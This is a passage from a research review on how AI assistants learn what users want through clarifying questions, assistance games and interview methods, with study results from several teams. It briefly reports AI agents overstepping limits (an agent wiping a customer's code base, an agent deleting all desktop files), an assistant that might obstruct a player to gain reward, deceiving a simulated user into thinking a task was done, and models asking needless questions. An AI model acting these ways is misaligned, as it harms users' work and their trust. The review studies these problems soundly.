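| REVOIR, no examples of other users | 50–52% | About one eleventh as many as an agent that always asks |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56–59% | About one fifth as many as the fine-tuned model |

An agent that always asked did about as well as REVOIR without examples of what other users liked, and about six points worse than REVOIR with them. Asking more questions evidently doesn't guarantee a better result. The examples raised REVOIR's score by about seven points, so part of its lead comes from better inferences about the user, as most of CAPE's lead did. Even the best version left more than 40% of the preferences unmet.

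ADAPT is also an odd test of the case against learning first, because REVOIR asked all its questions there before acting in the kitchen, while the rival methods could mix questions with actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reasonably see this as a handicap for REVOIR. Since REVOIR still beat those methods, the result supports deciding carefully which questions to ask and when to stop, but it can't show that an assistant gains by spreading its questions through the task.

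Both tests used only simulated users, who always had a definite intention, replied when asked and, where the rules allowed it, corrected wrong answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked people to check parts of the first test. These people agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grading in 41 of 57. REVOIR also worked with a simulated user who paid little attention. But whether asking or acting is better depends on how often real people notice and correct mistakes, which tests with simulated users can't measure. REVOIR is also myopic, like the method of Chajewska and colleagues.

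### Thinking harder and asking less

Letting a model think longer does not seem to make it better at asking questions or knowing when to stop, which suggests that these skills don't simply follow from general competence. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked for very few clarifications, and the extra reasoning improved correctness only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seem to have used the extra effort to improve their answer to one interpretation of the question, and little of it to consider whether the user meant something else.

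This is limited evidence against the critics' view as a prediction about today's systems, because the models were small and cheap, and larger models may behave differently. Prompts and settings also matter a great deal, and GPT-5.2 asked plenty of questions in the tests by Saracay and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a model that never compares the benefits of a question with its drawbacks can ask too little in one setting and too much in another. REVOIR used the same language models and made that comparison explicit, which was enough to change how much they asked.

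### Helping without a question

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant on an assistance game in which a player builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The player can see the plan for the house, but the assistant can't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

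Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but it failed. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly places blocks in the wrong spots, so it mainly learns to do nothing. Even after a lot of tuning, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. One of the changes rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by getting in the player's way and placing the blocks instead.

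Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses one part of a neural network to predict what the finished house will look like and another to predict what the player will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to look ahead and choose an action. The search accounts for how the player's future actions will change the assistant's predictions, so its plans can depend on things the assistant has yet to learn. This distinguishes AssistanceZero from the two modules that Shah argued against, which it may seem to resemble.

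The assistant needed a model of the player to train with, and the best one combined imitation of real players with planning. When paired with that model, AssistanceZero did much better than an assistant fine-tuned to imitate a human helper, much as chatbots are trained at an early stage.

| Assistant | House completed | Player model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
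| Fine-tuned to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

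This assistant had no way to ask a question. It started with work that required little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out a foundation once the player had marked the outline. It also learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Nobody programmed this behaviour. It emerged, as the theory predicts, because the assistant and the player shared a reward and only the player knew the goal.

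The game suits an assistant that acts first. Removing a wrong block takes one action, the player sees every mistake at once, and comparing the building with the plan gives the exact reward. Few of these advantages apply to an email. The study also had only 16 participants, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game.

### When the assistant is wrong about people

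Every method so far relies on a model of how a person with a given goal would behave. If that model is wrong, the assistant can misread an answer, a silence or a demonstration, and become confident about the wrong goal. One reason the model may be wrong is that people are sometimes still learning what they want (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*).

Assuming that people are perfectly rational seems to work especially badly. In the grid experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did best when it expected a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. It learned nothing when it expected pure noise, and when it expected perfection, many different goals led to the same predicted path, so the human could not show it which goal was right. Similarly, in the Minecraft project, player models that simply maximised reward predicted people's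 actions poorly, built much faster than people could, and produced the least helpful assistants.

A model of people can be useful without being very accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on only 18 building sessions by five people, and the resulting assistant still helped 16 others. REVOIR's model of the user also differed from the simulated user in its tests, but this is less reassuring because language models produced both and may share the same misconceptions about people. An assistant can also treat a person's typical mistakes as uncertain and learn about them along with the goal, although this makes the computation even harder.

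### Errors that cannot be undone

The case for acting first was stronger when errors could be corrected, but some errors can't be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention a case from 2025 in which an AI agent made by the company Replit wiped a customer's code base during a test run. Suppose the penalty for a wrong action is 100 instead of 1. A question with a penalty of 0.05 is then worth asking until the assistant is 99.95% sure its action is right.

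An agent that avoids disaster with a probability of 99.9% at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees don't help, because they rely on trying everything and recovering from mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell let an agent ask a mentor a limited number of questions, and judge it by its chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe.

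Their first result is that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their second result is an exception, which applies when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that standard methods can learn and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations. For that case they give an algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero while its performance approaches the mentor's. Both conditions are substantial, because the mentor has to know the safe action and the agent has to recognise when a situation is unlike any it has asked about.

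How easily an action can be undone can also change within a single task. An email is easy to correct until it is sent, so the assistant can draft one to the landlord using its best guess, show it to the tenant, and ask before sending it. This follows the plan for Alice's pie, which puts the reversible work first and the question just before the step that commits the user. It also partly addresses the worry that users won't notice mistakes, since asking the tenant to approve the email draws their attention to it.

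### A standard for behaviour or a way to train

In the TalkRL interview, Shah uses the assistance game mainly to describe how a finished system should reason, and separates this from how developers train it. Ordinary human feedback could in principle produce a system that behaves like a good player of an assistance game, but it could equally produce one that settles on a goal and pursues it. Hadfield-Menell expressed a similar view in an interview with AXRP (2021), agreeing with the host that assistance games are a method of analysis, useful for noticing the problems that arise when people specify what they want.

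Such a framework may be of little use to developers during training, when there is usually no user to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues propose bringing the game into training by simulating the user. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and a second model that knew the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. A clarifying question would then raise the assistant's score whenever it led to a better result. An assistant that persuaded the simulated person that all was well without completing the task would still score badly. They tested the approach with blocks and left the language version for later work. The success of that version would depend on how closely the simulated person resembled a real one.

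## Language models that interview people

The tenant can tell an assistant in one sentence that the landlord is a friend who takes offence easily. An assistant that could only ask the tenant to choose between pairs of emails might need dozens of choices to learn this. Language models make such answers usable because they can word a question, interpret the reply and follow up on it.

A language model can ask people to explain their choices in free text. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People infer that the student wanted small classes, but the standard statistical model treats every difference between the two universities as an equally plausible cause, including their alphabetical order. Asking the student why would probably settle it. A language model can also ask for a general rule.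 If someone says they avoid caffeine after 2 pm, the model doesn't need to ask about each afternoon drink separately. It can also invent cases to find out where a rule stops applying. If a user thinks it is acceptable for a starving person to steal bread, the model can ask about a person whose dog is starving, even if no pool of examples contains that case.

To find out whether such interviews work, researchers compare a system's predictions with decisions that the same people make afterwards on new cases.

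### Five minutes with GPT-4

Li and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 388 participants, who each had five minutes to explain one of three things: which news articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. The email task concerns beliefs more than tastes, and a system might need to know someone's beliefs to teach them.

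GPT-4 conducted the interviews. At each turn it received a description of the task, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative next question. The experiment compared three kinds of question:

- invented examples, such as a made-up article about fusion cuisine that the participant might want to read
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant enjoys articles about health and wellness
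- open questions, such as what hobbies the participant has and why they find them interesting

Other participants had no interviewer and spent up to five minutes writing a prompt that described their preferences. For news, two more groups labelled real articles from a collection of 160,000. One group saw random articles, and the other saw articles picked by an active-learning method that rotated through 15 clusters to cover different subjects. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

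All participants in a task then judged the same test cases, which were 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 possible email addresses. GPT-4 read what each participant had provided and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this score had improved after each minute of the interview and took the area under the curve. An interview that raised the score by 0.1 in the first minute therefore produced a much larger area than one that did so in the last.

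For news and bread, all three kinds of interview led to significantly better predictions than no information about the participant. For emails, only the invented examples did. Open questions were significantly better than the other ways of providing information for news, while for bread no kind of interview was significantly better than a written prompt. Interviews were significantly better than written prompts for emails, but those prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one that ended in .edu.

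Part of the interviews' advantage was speed. They were still generally ahead after the full five minutes, but the differences were often no longer significant. The results also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open questions were still ahead for news but did less well for emails, because GPT-4o read too much into careless answers. For example, after one participant said that an address need not contain a full stop after the @ sign, GPT-4o predicted that they would reject an address that had one.

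People who wrote prompts tended to overestimate how much of their preferences they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the coverage of their news preferences at 5.3 before they saw the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. For bread, the rating fell only from 5.4 to 4.8. This fits the main result, since an interviewer has less to add when people can already anticipate the relevant cases.

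The interviews might have changed what people wanted. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of participants who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who did so after writing a prompt. The shares were about the same, so the interviews evidently did not push everyone in one direction. But this comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, such as ten people becoming stricter about theft and ten becoming more lenient. It would also miss any change that five minutes of writing causes as well.

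Li and colleagues first published these results in 2023, using a version of GPT-4 from June of that year. Current models are far more capable and may well ask better questions. The test sets were also small because each participant had to judge every case, and 16 articles can't represent everything a person might read.

GPT-4 generated the questions through prompting alone. It was instructed to ask informative questions, but the method did not calculate how informative each one was. The format needed tight control because, in early trials with unrestricted conversation, the model repeated itself or lost track of the task. Mixtral, an open model that the team also tried, tended to fixate on whatever a user mentioned first. For example, when one user asked to talk about running after many questions about post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running builds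 resilience for emergencies.

### Letting a probabilistic model choose the question

A calculation like the ones in CAPE could keep an interviewer from getting stuck in this way, but it needs a list of things to ask about. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system in which a language model supplies the list and the wording, and a probabilistic model chooses the questions.

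GPT-4 first names ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then estimates how much weight the user gives each feature, with more initial uncertainty for those GPT-4 ranked highly. Every question compares two imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features give 45 such articles and 990 possible pairs, few enough for OPEN to estimate the information gain of every pair and choose the one with the highest. If the user's liking for science is already clear but their views on politics and sport are uncertain, OPEN might compare an article about science and politics with one about science and sport. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into an ordinary question with sample articles. The user picks one, and OPEN updates its estimates using the Bradley–Terry formula.

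Handa and colleagues tested OPEN and several alternatives, each on about 40 people. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The measure was again improvement over time, here in the share of choices predicted correctly.

OPEN did best overall. Predictions improved less when GPT-4 chose the comparisons itself. They also improved less when OPEN chose the questions but GPT-4 made the predictions from the answers, so keeping an explicit record of the weights was itself useful. Predictions were significantly worse for participants who saw the comparisons as bare lists of features, without GPT-4's sentences and sample articles, and one of these participants reported being "thoroughly confused".

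Participants' own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly. This may be partly because a ranking shows that someone prefers science to sport but not by how much. Reducing OPEN's weights to a ranking also made its predictions worse.

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than comparisons. But OPEN can't use open questions, because its belief update only accepts a choice between A and B. It chooses questions in a principled way, but users can't give the reasons and rules that make free text attractive. Handa and colleagues leave combining this way of choosing questions with free-text answers to future work. They also tested OPEN only on news articles, with a fixed list of features, so a preference missing from GPT-4's list could never come up.

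### Talking through examples

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) combined examples with questions about reasons. They asked 21 people what it means for a simulated robot to behave respectfully. The robot picks apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, one of which it owns.

The system first shows a few scenes chosen to be as different as possible, and the participant explains in one to three sentences whether the robot is being respectful. A language model guesses what the participant is basing these judgements on, such as whether the robot stays in its own orchard, and suggests other things to consider, such as whether it picks up litter. The participant replies and may reassess the scenes. Next, the system asks about the scene it is least certain how to classify. Finally, a language model reads the whole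 conversation and acts as a reward model for that person, labelling new scenes as respectful or not.

Participants meant very different things by respect. Together they used 12 criteria, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Some thought the robot could enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had entered its orchard first. Others cared whether the robot collected litter before apples.

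A second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. In both studies, participants labelled 50 scenes after the conversation, and the team used 20 of those scenes to test the predictions. The table compares the full conversation with a version that used only the participants' explanations of the scenes, and with small neural networks trained on labels. The times for 30 labels are estimated from how long participants took to label all 50.

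| Source of the predictions | Respectful robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68% (16 minutes) | 65% (18 minutes) |
| Explanations of scenes only | 59% | 53% |
| 30 of the person's own labels | 59% (about 8 minutes) | 79% (about 7 minutes) |
| 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The accuracy figures for the robot weight respectful and disrespectful scenes equally, so guessing would score 50%. Pooling everyone's labels did no better than guessing, because people disagreed about what the labels meant. Each person needed a separate model, and the conversation produced the best ones.

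Participants agreed more about the car, and ordinary labels worked much better there. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2025 version of the work, Blair and colleagues conclude that conversations are most useful when people disagree and examples are scarce. They correctly describe the method as sample-efficient, since it needed only four scenes per person for the robot and six for the car. But a conversation took about twice as long as labelling 30 scenes, or longer. Labelling might take more time without the conversation, because participants labelled the scenes afterwards, when they had already thought the matter through.

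The full conversation's lead over the explanations alone is also hard to interpret. The full version used more information from each participant, and that information took longer to provide. In a fairer test, participants would use the extra time to explain more scenes. Several participants also said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect, so the conversation partly shaped the judgements it was later used to predict.

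### Turning the answers into rules

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) developed an interviewer called CLIPR and tested it with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. CLIPR searches example requests to find preferences it hasn't yet learned, asks the user about them, and condenses the answers into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". The rules are short enough for the user to read, and one model can use rules written by another.

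In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked up to five open questions about kitchen preferences and then chose between responses to ambiguous requests. The study compared CLIPR with Li and colleagues' open-question method, which keeps the raw transcript, and with CIPHER, which learns from continual corrections.

| Requests | CLIPR | Open questions, raw transcript | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
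| New kinds of request | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR was significantly better than both CIPHER and the raw transcript method on familiar requests, but on new ones it was significantly better only than CIPHER. Its lead over the transcript method may not be due to the rules alone. CLIPR also uses feedback on its decisions to detect when its accuracy drops, and then asks for clarification, which the transcript method doesn't do. When Hyk and Saisubramanian let the transcript method ask a simulated user up to 15 questions about the same kitchen, it was right about every familiar request.

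The study also used the same preference profile for all three methods, so that changes of mind would not affect the comparison. The comparison therefore measures how well each method recovers stable preferences rather than how well it predicts new decisions.

Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, but such approval is weaker evidence than it seems. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked 899 people to make 20 choices each, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, two-thirds of the participants saw three plain-language guesses about what they liked, such as emotional depth in a film. Some of them could confirm or delete each guess, and others could adjust it on a five-level scale.

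Adjusting the guesses improved predictions of participants' other choices by 2.3 percentage points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Confirming or deleting them added 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films. The film participants still clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes and rated its predictions as more accurate. People can recognise themselves in a description that doesn't help predict their choices, so an interviewing model needs to be tested on how well it predicts decisions as well as on whether people approve of its descriptions.

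This method suggests a way to shorten interviews, though it isn't an interview itself. The system states its guess about the person's preferences and lets them correct it, which takes less effort than writing an answer from scratch. The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices.

### What an interview costs the person

Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment generally found interviews less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. Open questions, which gave the best predictions for news, saved less effort. Handa and colleagues found about the same mental demand for every method they tried. In the kitchen study, participants said CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating than continually correcting a system.

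These ratings come from people who had signed up to answer questions. Someone who just wants an email written may be less patient, particularly if the questions seem pointless. In a study by Handa and colleagues, one participant who answered GPT-4's open questions complained that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept asking the same thing.

Whether an interview is worth the user's time depends on how often the system can use the answers. If each bad recommendation wastes 30 seconds, a five-minute interview saves as much time as it takes once it has prevented ten of them, which could happen within weeks in a news app. The tenant could write the whole email to the landlord in five minutes, so the system should probably ask at most one or two questions.

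An interview also collects personal information. Li and colleagues cite psychology research showing that small amounts of information about a person can predict a much broader range of characteristics. Open questions are especially revealing because people decide how much to say. A person who is asked why they read about health may mention an illness, even though the recommender doesn't need that information. The participants could skip questions that made them uncomfortable, but a user can't easily judge what a model might infer from a harmless-looking answer.

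Researchers have measured effort more than privacy, and in none of these interview experiments did they ask participants how they felt about what they had revealed. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) comes closer to addressing this. In that study, 18 regular ChatGPT users evaluated personal inferences drawn from their own conversation histories and discussed who should have access to them. A group that small can show what kinds of objections people have, but not how common they are.

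A system can limit the exposure by using the value of information to choose its questions, asking only those whose answers could change its decision. It can also store less of what it learns. An assistant choosing a drink for the user needs the rule about caffeine after 2 pm, but not a record of the conversation about insomnia that led to the rule.

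## Training models to ask, and how well they do it

The assistant is unlikely to ask whether the landlord is a friend if its training taught it to treat questions as poor replies. The case for treating elicitation as a separate problem rested on the assumption that training on fixed feedback doesn't by itself teach a model to find out what its user wants. Several teams have now trained models to ask, and their experiments show which part of ordinary training discourages models from asking.

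### Judging a question by what follows it

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that models rarely ask clarifying questions because annotators judge one reply at a time, and so prefer a direct answer over a question that hasn't helped anyone yet. Earlier work cited in *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives this some independent support, since it found that RLHF was associated with fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

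Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to let annotators answer the clarifying question and read the model's next reply before choosing. In the back-pain example, the question "technical or simple?" would then satisfy everyone and beat the technical answer, which satisfies only 60%. If everyone wanted the technical answer, the two would tie, and the method breaks ties in favour of answering directly.

That tie-break is the only penalty for asking. If 95% wanted the technical answer, asking would still score higher, 100 to 95, even though by the earlier calculation, which counted the user's effort, the assistant should just answer.

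Zhang and colleagues used simulated users instead of annotators in their experiment. They started with factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which annotators had previously recorded one or more acceptable answers. For each acceptable answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. A model wrote six clarifying questions, the simulated users replied, and the question that led to the most correct final answers ranked first. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on these rankings. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons.

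The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of acceptable answers it found.

| Model | Answers at once | Asks, before preference training | Asks, trained on single-turn scores | Asks, trained on the later turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
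| Gemma (7 billion) | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging the later turn added between 4 and 6 points. But both rankings compared questions with other questions, so the result shows that single-turn scores are bad at picking which question to ask. It doesn't show that annotators prefer answers over questions, as originally suspected. Starling was also a general-purpose model, while the later-turn rankings used the correct answers for this kind of task.

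The simulated users also had an unrealistic advantage. GPT-4, which played them in the test, saw the answer each user was looking for, so it could give hints that a real user who didn't know the answer could not. Asking helped about as much on questions with a single interpretation as on ambiguous ones, which suggests that the replies did contain hints. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that included the answer itself, but that filter can miss hints.

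They also trained models to choose between asking and answering, which was harder. The Llama 2 version asked a clarifying question for about 56% of the test questions. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same rate of asking. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right.

These results narrow the premise about fixed feedback. Later-turn labels teach a model to ask better questions, and they would still be fixed feedback if a developer gathered them all before training. The problem seems to come from judging one turn at a time rather than from collecting the judgements in advance.

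### STaR-GATE: learning from the questions that worked

Andukuri and colleagues let a model learn from its own best questions. Three language models take part. Mistral 7B asks the questions. Mixtral, a larger model, plays a user with an invented persona, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn. GPT-4 reads the persona and writes an ideal answer to the user's request. Training then goes as follows:

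1. The questioner receives a request, such as one for advice on a job interview, and holds ten separate conversations with the same simulated user, asking up to three questions in each.
2. Each conversation gets a score, which is log p(ideal answer | request, conversation). Here p is the probability that the original Mistral model, after reading the conversation, would write GPT-4's answer.
3. The highest-scoring conversation stays and the other nine go.
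4. The original model trains on the questions in the surviving conversations, and on the answers that the questioner itself wrote after them.
5. The new questioner repeats the process with other requests and personas.

Suppose the simulated user is a tenant whose landlord is an old friend, so GPT-4's ideal email is gentle. A conversation that covers the friendship makes a gentle email more probable, while one about the age of the boiler barely does. The first conversation is kept for training, even though nobody has labelled its questions as good.

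After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. Better questions explain only part of this gain, because the trained model had also learned to use what the user told it. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write answers based on the trained model's conversations, those answers beat the original model's earlier ones at most 57% of the time, and only 50% after a third round.

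Two failed variants show why the fourth step is needed. A model trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. A model trained on GPT-4's ideal answers learned to invent facts about the user, because those answers used details of the persona that had never come up in the conversation.

GPT-4 wrote the personas and the ideal answers and then judged the results, so the 72% partly measures agreement with GPT-4's idea of a personalized answer. One ideal answer, for an astrophysicist who relaxes by sailing, advises her to find a routine before the interview that calms her as sailing does. A real applicant might regard that advice as padding.

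### CollabLLM: rewarding the rest of the conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training an assistant with a simulated person who has a hidden task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built a system along these lines for writing, programming and mathematics. For each reply that the model might give, they simulate the next few turns several times, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who has a goal in mind. The reward for the reply is

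the average over simulated futures of [ task score + interactivity − min(λ · tokens, 1) ]

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct solution to a maths problem. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Tokens are the pieces of text in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily its length counts. Unlike the rule of Zhang and colleagues, this reward subtracts something for every question. Standard algorithms such as DPO then train the model to give replies with higher rewards. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing time.

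In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words without being asked. CollabLLM first asked which kind of splitting the user wanted. A language model that rated only the immediate reply scored the one with the unrequested extras higher, while scoring based on simulated continuations of the conversation gave the question a much higher reward. Zhang and colleagues predicted this reversal, but this is a single case, with a model in the annotator's place.

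| Result with simulated users | Original model | Original model, told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the target (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise these gains as an average improvement of 18.5% over the best alternative. That figure is relative, and the absolute gains over simply instructing the model to ask questions are two to four points. Interactivity rose much more, but training rewarded it directly.

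In a test with people, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who had the original model. Instructing the original model to ask questions did not save time. It led to needless questions, and one participant complained of getting the same ones "over and over". CollabLLM also makes suggestions, so we can't tell from this study how much its questions contributed.

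CollabLLM also asks too often. On questions it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) look for a signal of when a question is worth asking. They give the same request to several language models, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. High entropy means that the answers vary widely, probably because the request is missing something. They also have a reasoning model check whether the request lacks essential information, and another model settles disagreements between the two checks. They use the resulting labels to train a single model, without any human annotation.

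Disagreement between models is an imperfect substitute for disagreement between users. If every model gives the technical answer to the question about back pain, the entropy is zero even though 40% of users want something else, and only the second check could detect that.

### How untrained asking goes wrong

Most users talk to general-purpose models that none of these teams trained. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and social situations, and paired each problem with ten of 100 invented personas, for a total of 10,000 combinations. Each persona had its own preferences about how the solution should be explained.

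Every model answered in three ways: without knowing anything about the user, after a conversation in which it could ask questions for up to five turns, and with the full list of preferences. GPT-4.1 graded how well each answer suited the persona. The score for asking is

100 × (after asking − generic) / (full list − generic)

If a generic answer scores 2.8 out of 5, an answer based on the full list of the user's preferences scores 4.3, and an answer given after asking questions scores 3.1, the model has closed 20% of the gap. A negative percentage means the user would have been better off with the generic answer.

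The score was negative for 61 of the 210 model-test pairs, or 29%. Each score summarises many conversations, so this does not mean that 29% of conversations went wrong, although people often quote the figure that way. On a test of logic, 11 of the 21 models did worse after asking questions, while Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini improved on all ten tests. No model closed more than about 40% of the gap on any test.

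The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But forcing them to ask two, four or eight questions lowered their scores in mathematics and science and raised them only in social reasoning. Part of the difficulty is therefore using the answers. Even when the models were given the full list of preferences without a conversation, the share of problems they solved fell from 65.2% to 61.8%, and after a conversation it was 60.1%.

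Some of the preferences were peculiar. One persona, a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi, had 23 preferences for the answer to a maths problem about the number of dancers at a school party, including one for gardening analogies. A few questions could not uncover all 23, and a model that changes its answer to fit a newly learned preference may stop meeting several others that the answer already met. CAPE's tests used a filtered version of the same benchmark, with far fewer preferences per user.

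These models date from 2024 and 2025. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet, and found mostly the opposite fault. Their tasks are puzzles with exact solutions, so the test needs neither a simulated user nor a model as judge. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and hasn't said whether a short commute matters more than a low rent. The correct response depends on the flats available:

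- If one flat is best under either ranking, the model should choose it without asking.
- If the two rankings lead to different flats, the model should ask about the ranking.
- If no flat meets the group's requirements, the model should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

In the first case, asking a question has no value of information, however uncertain the model is. Each such task is paired with one that has the same gap but does require the model to intervene, so a model that always asks gets half the tasks wrong.

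GPT-6 Astra chose correctly on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, compared with less than 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a change. Claude 5 Sonnet got about 22% and 4% wrong, respectively. Both models reliably detected missing information but often treated it as important when it wasn't.

Much of this disappeared when the instructions changed. On another 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both twins right 77% of the time with the original wording and 98% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of reply had to contain. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. A model's readiness to ask evidently varies with the wording of the prompt, as it did with reasoning effort in the tests of REVOIR, so a single test can't measure it as a stable trait. In the puzzles, any question that could change the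 choice also counts as worth asking, so they can't show whether a model weighs the benefit of a question against the user's time.

### What developers want, and what they measure

In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. The rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a later version, also include stating assumptions.

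The October 2025 version applies the idea to agents that act on a user's behalf. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate. This is close to a value-of-information rule, since the assistant asks about assumptions that would change what it does if they were wrong.

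Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* also distinguishes gaps an agent can fill itself, for instance by looking something up, from those only the user can settle because they concern preference or intent. The company wants its models to tell these apart, and says that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Neither company's guidance quantifies the trade-off.

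Anthropic has analysed how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. The figures cover about 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions that MarketNews reproduced. The software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. The Decoder adds that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest.

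Not all of these stops elicit preferences. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* gives the most common reasons from the same analysis: to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%), and to clarify a vague request (13%). The first and third reasons fit elicitation best and together account for nearly half of the stops.

It is encouraging that Claude asks more on harder tasks, but we can't tell from these rates whether it asks at the right moments. We would also need to know how often a question changed the result and how often Claude guessed wrongly without asking. The most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context. A question from Claude might have made some of those interruptions unnecessary, though in other cases neither Claude nor the user could have known beforehand that the information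 would matter.

### From simulated users to people

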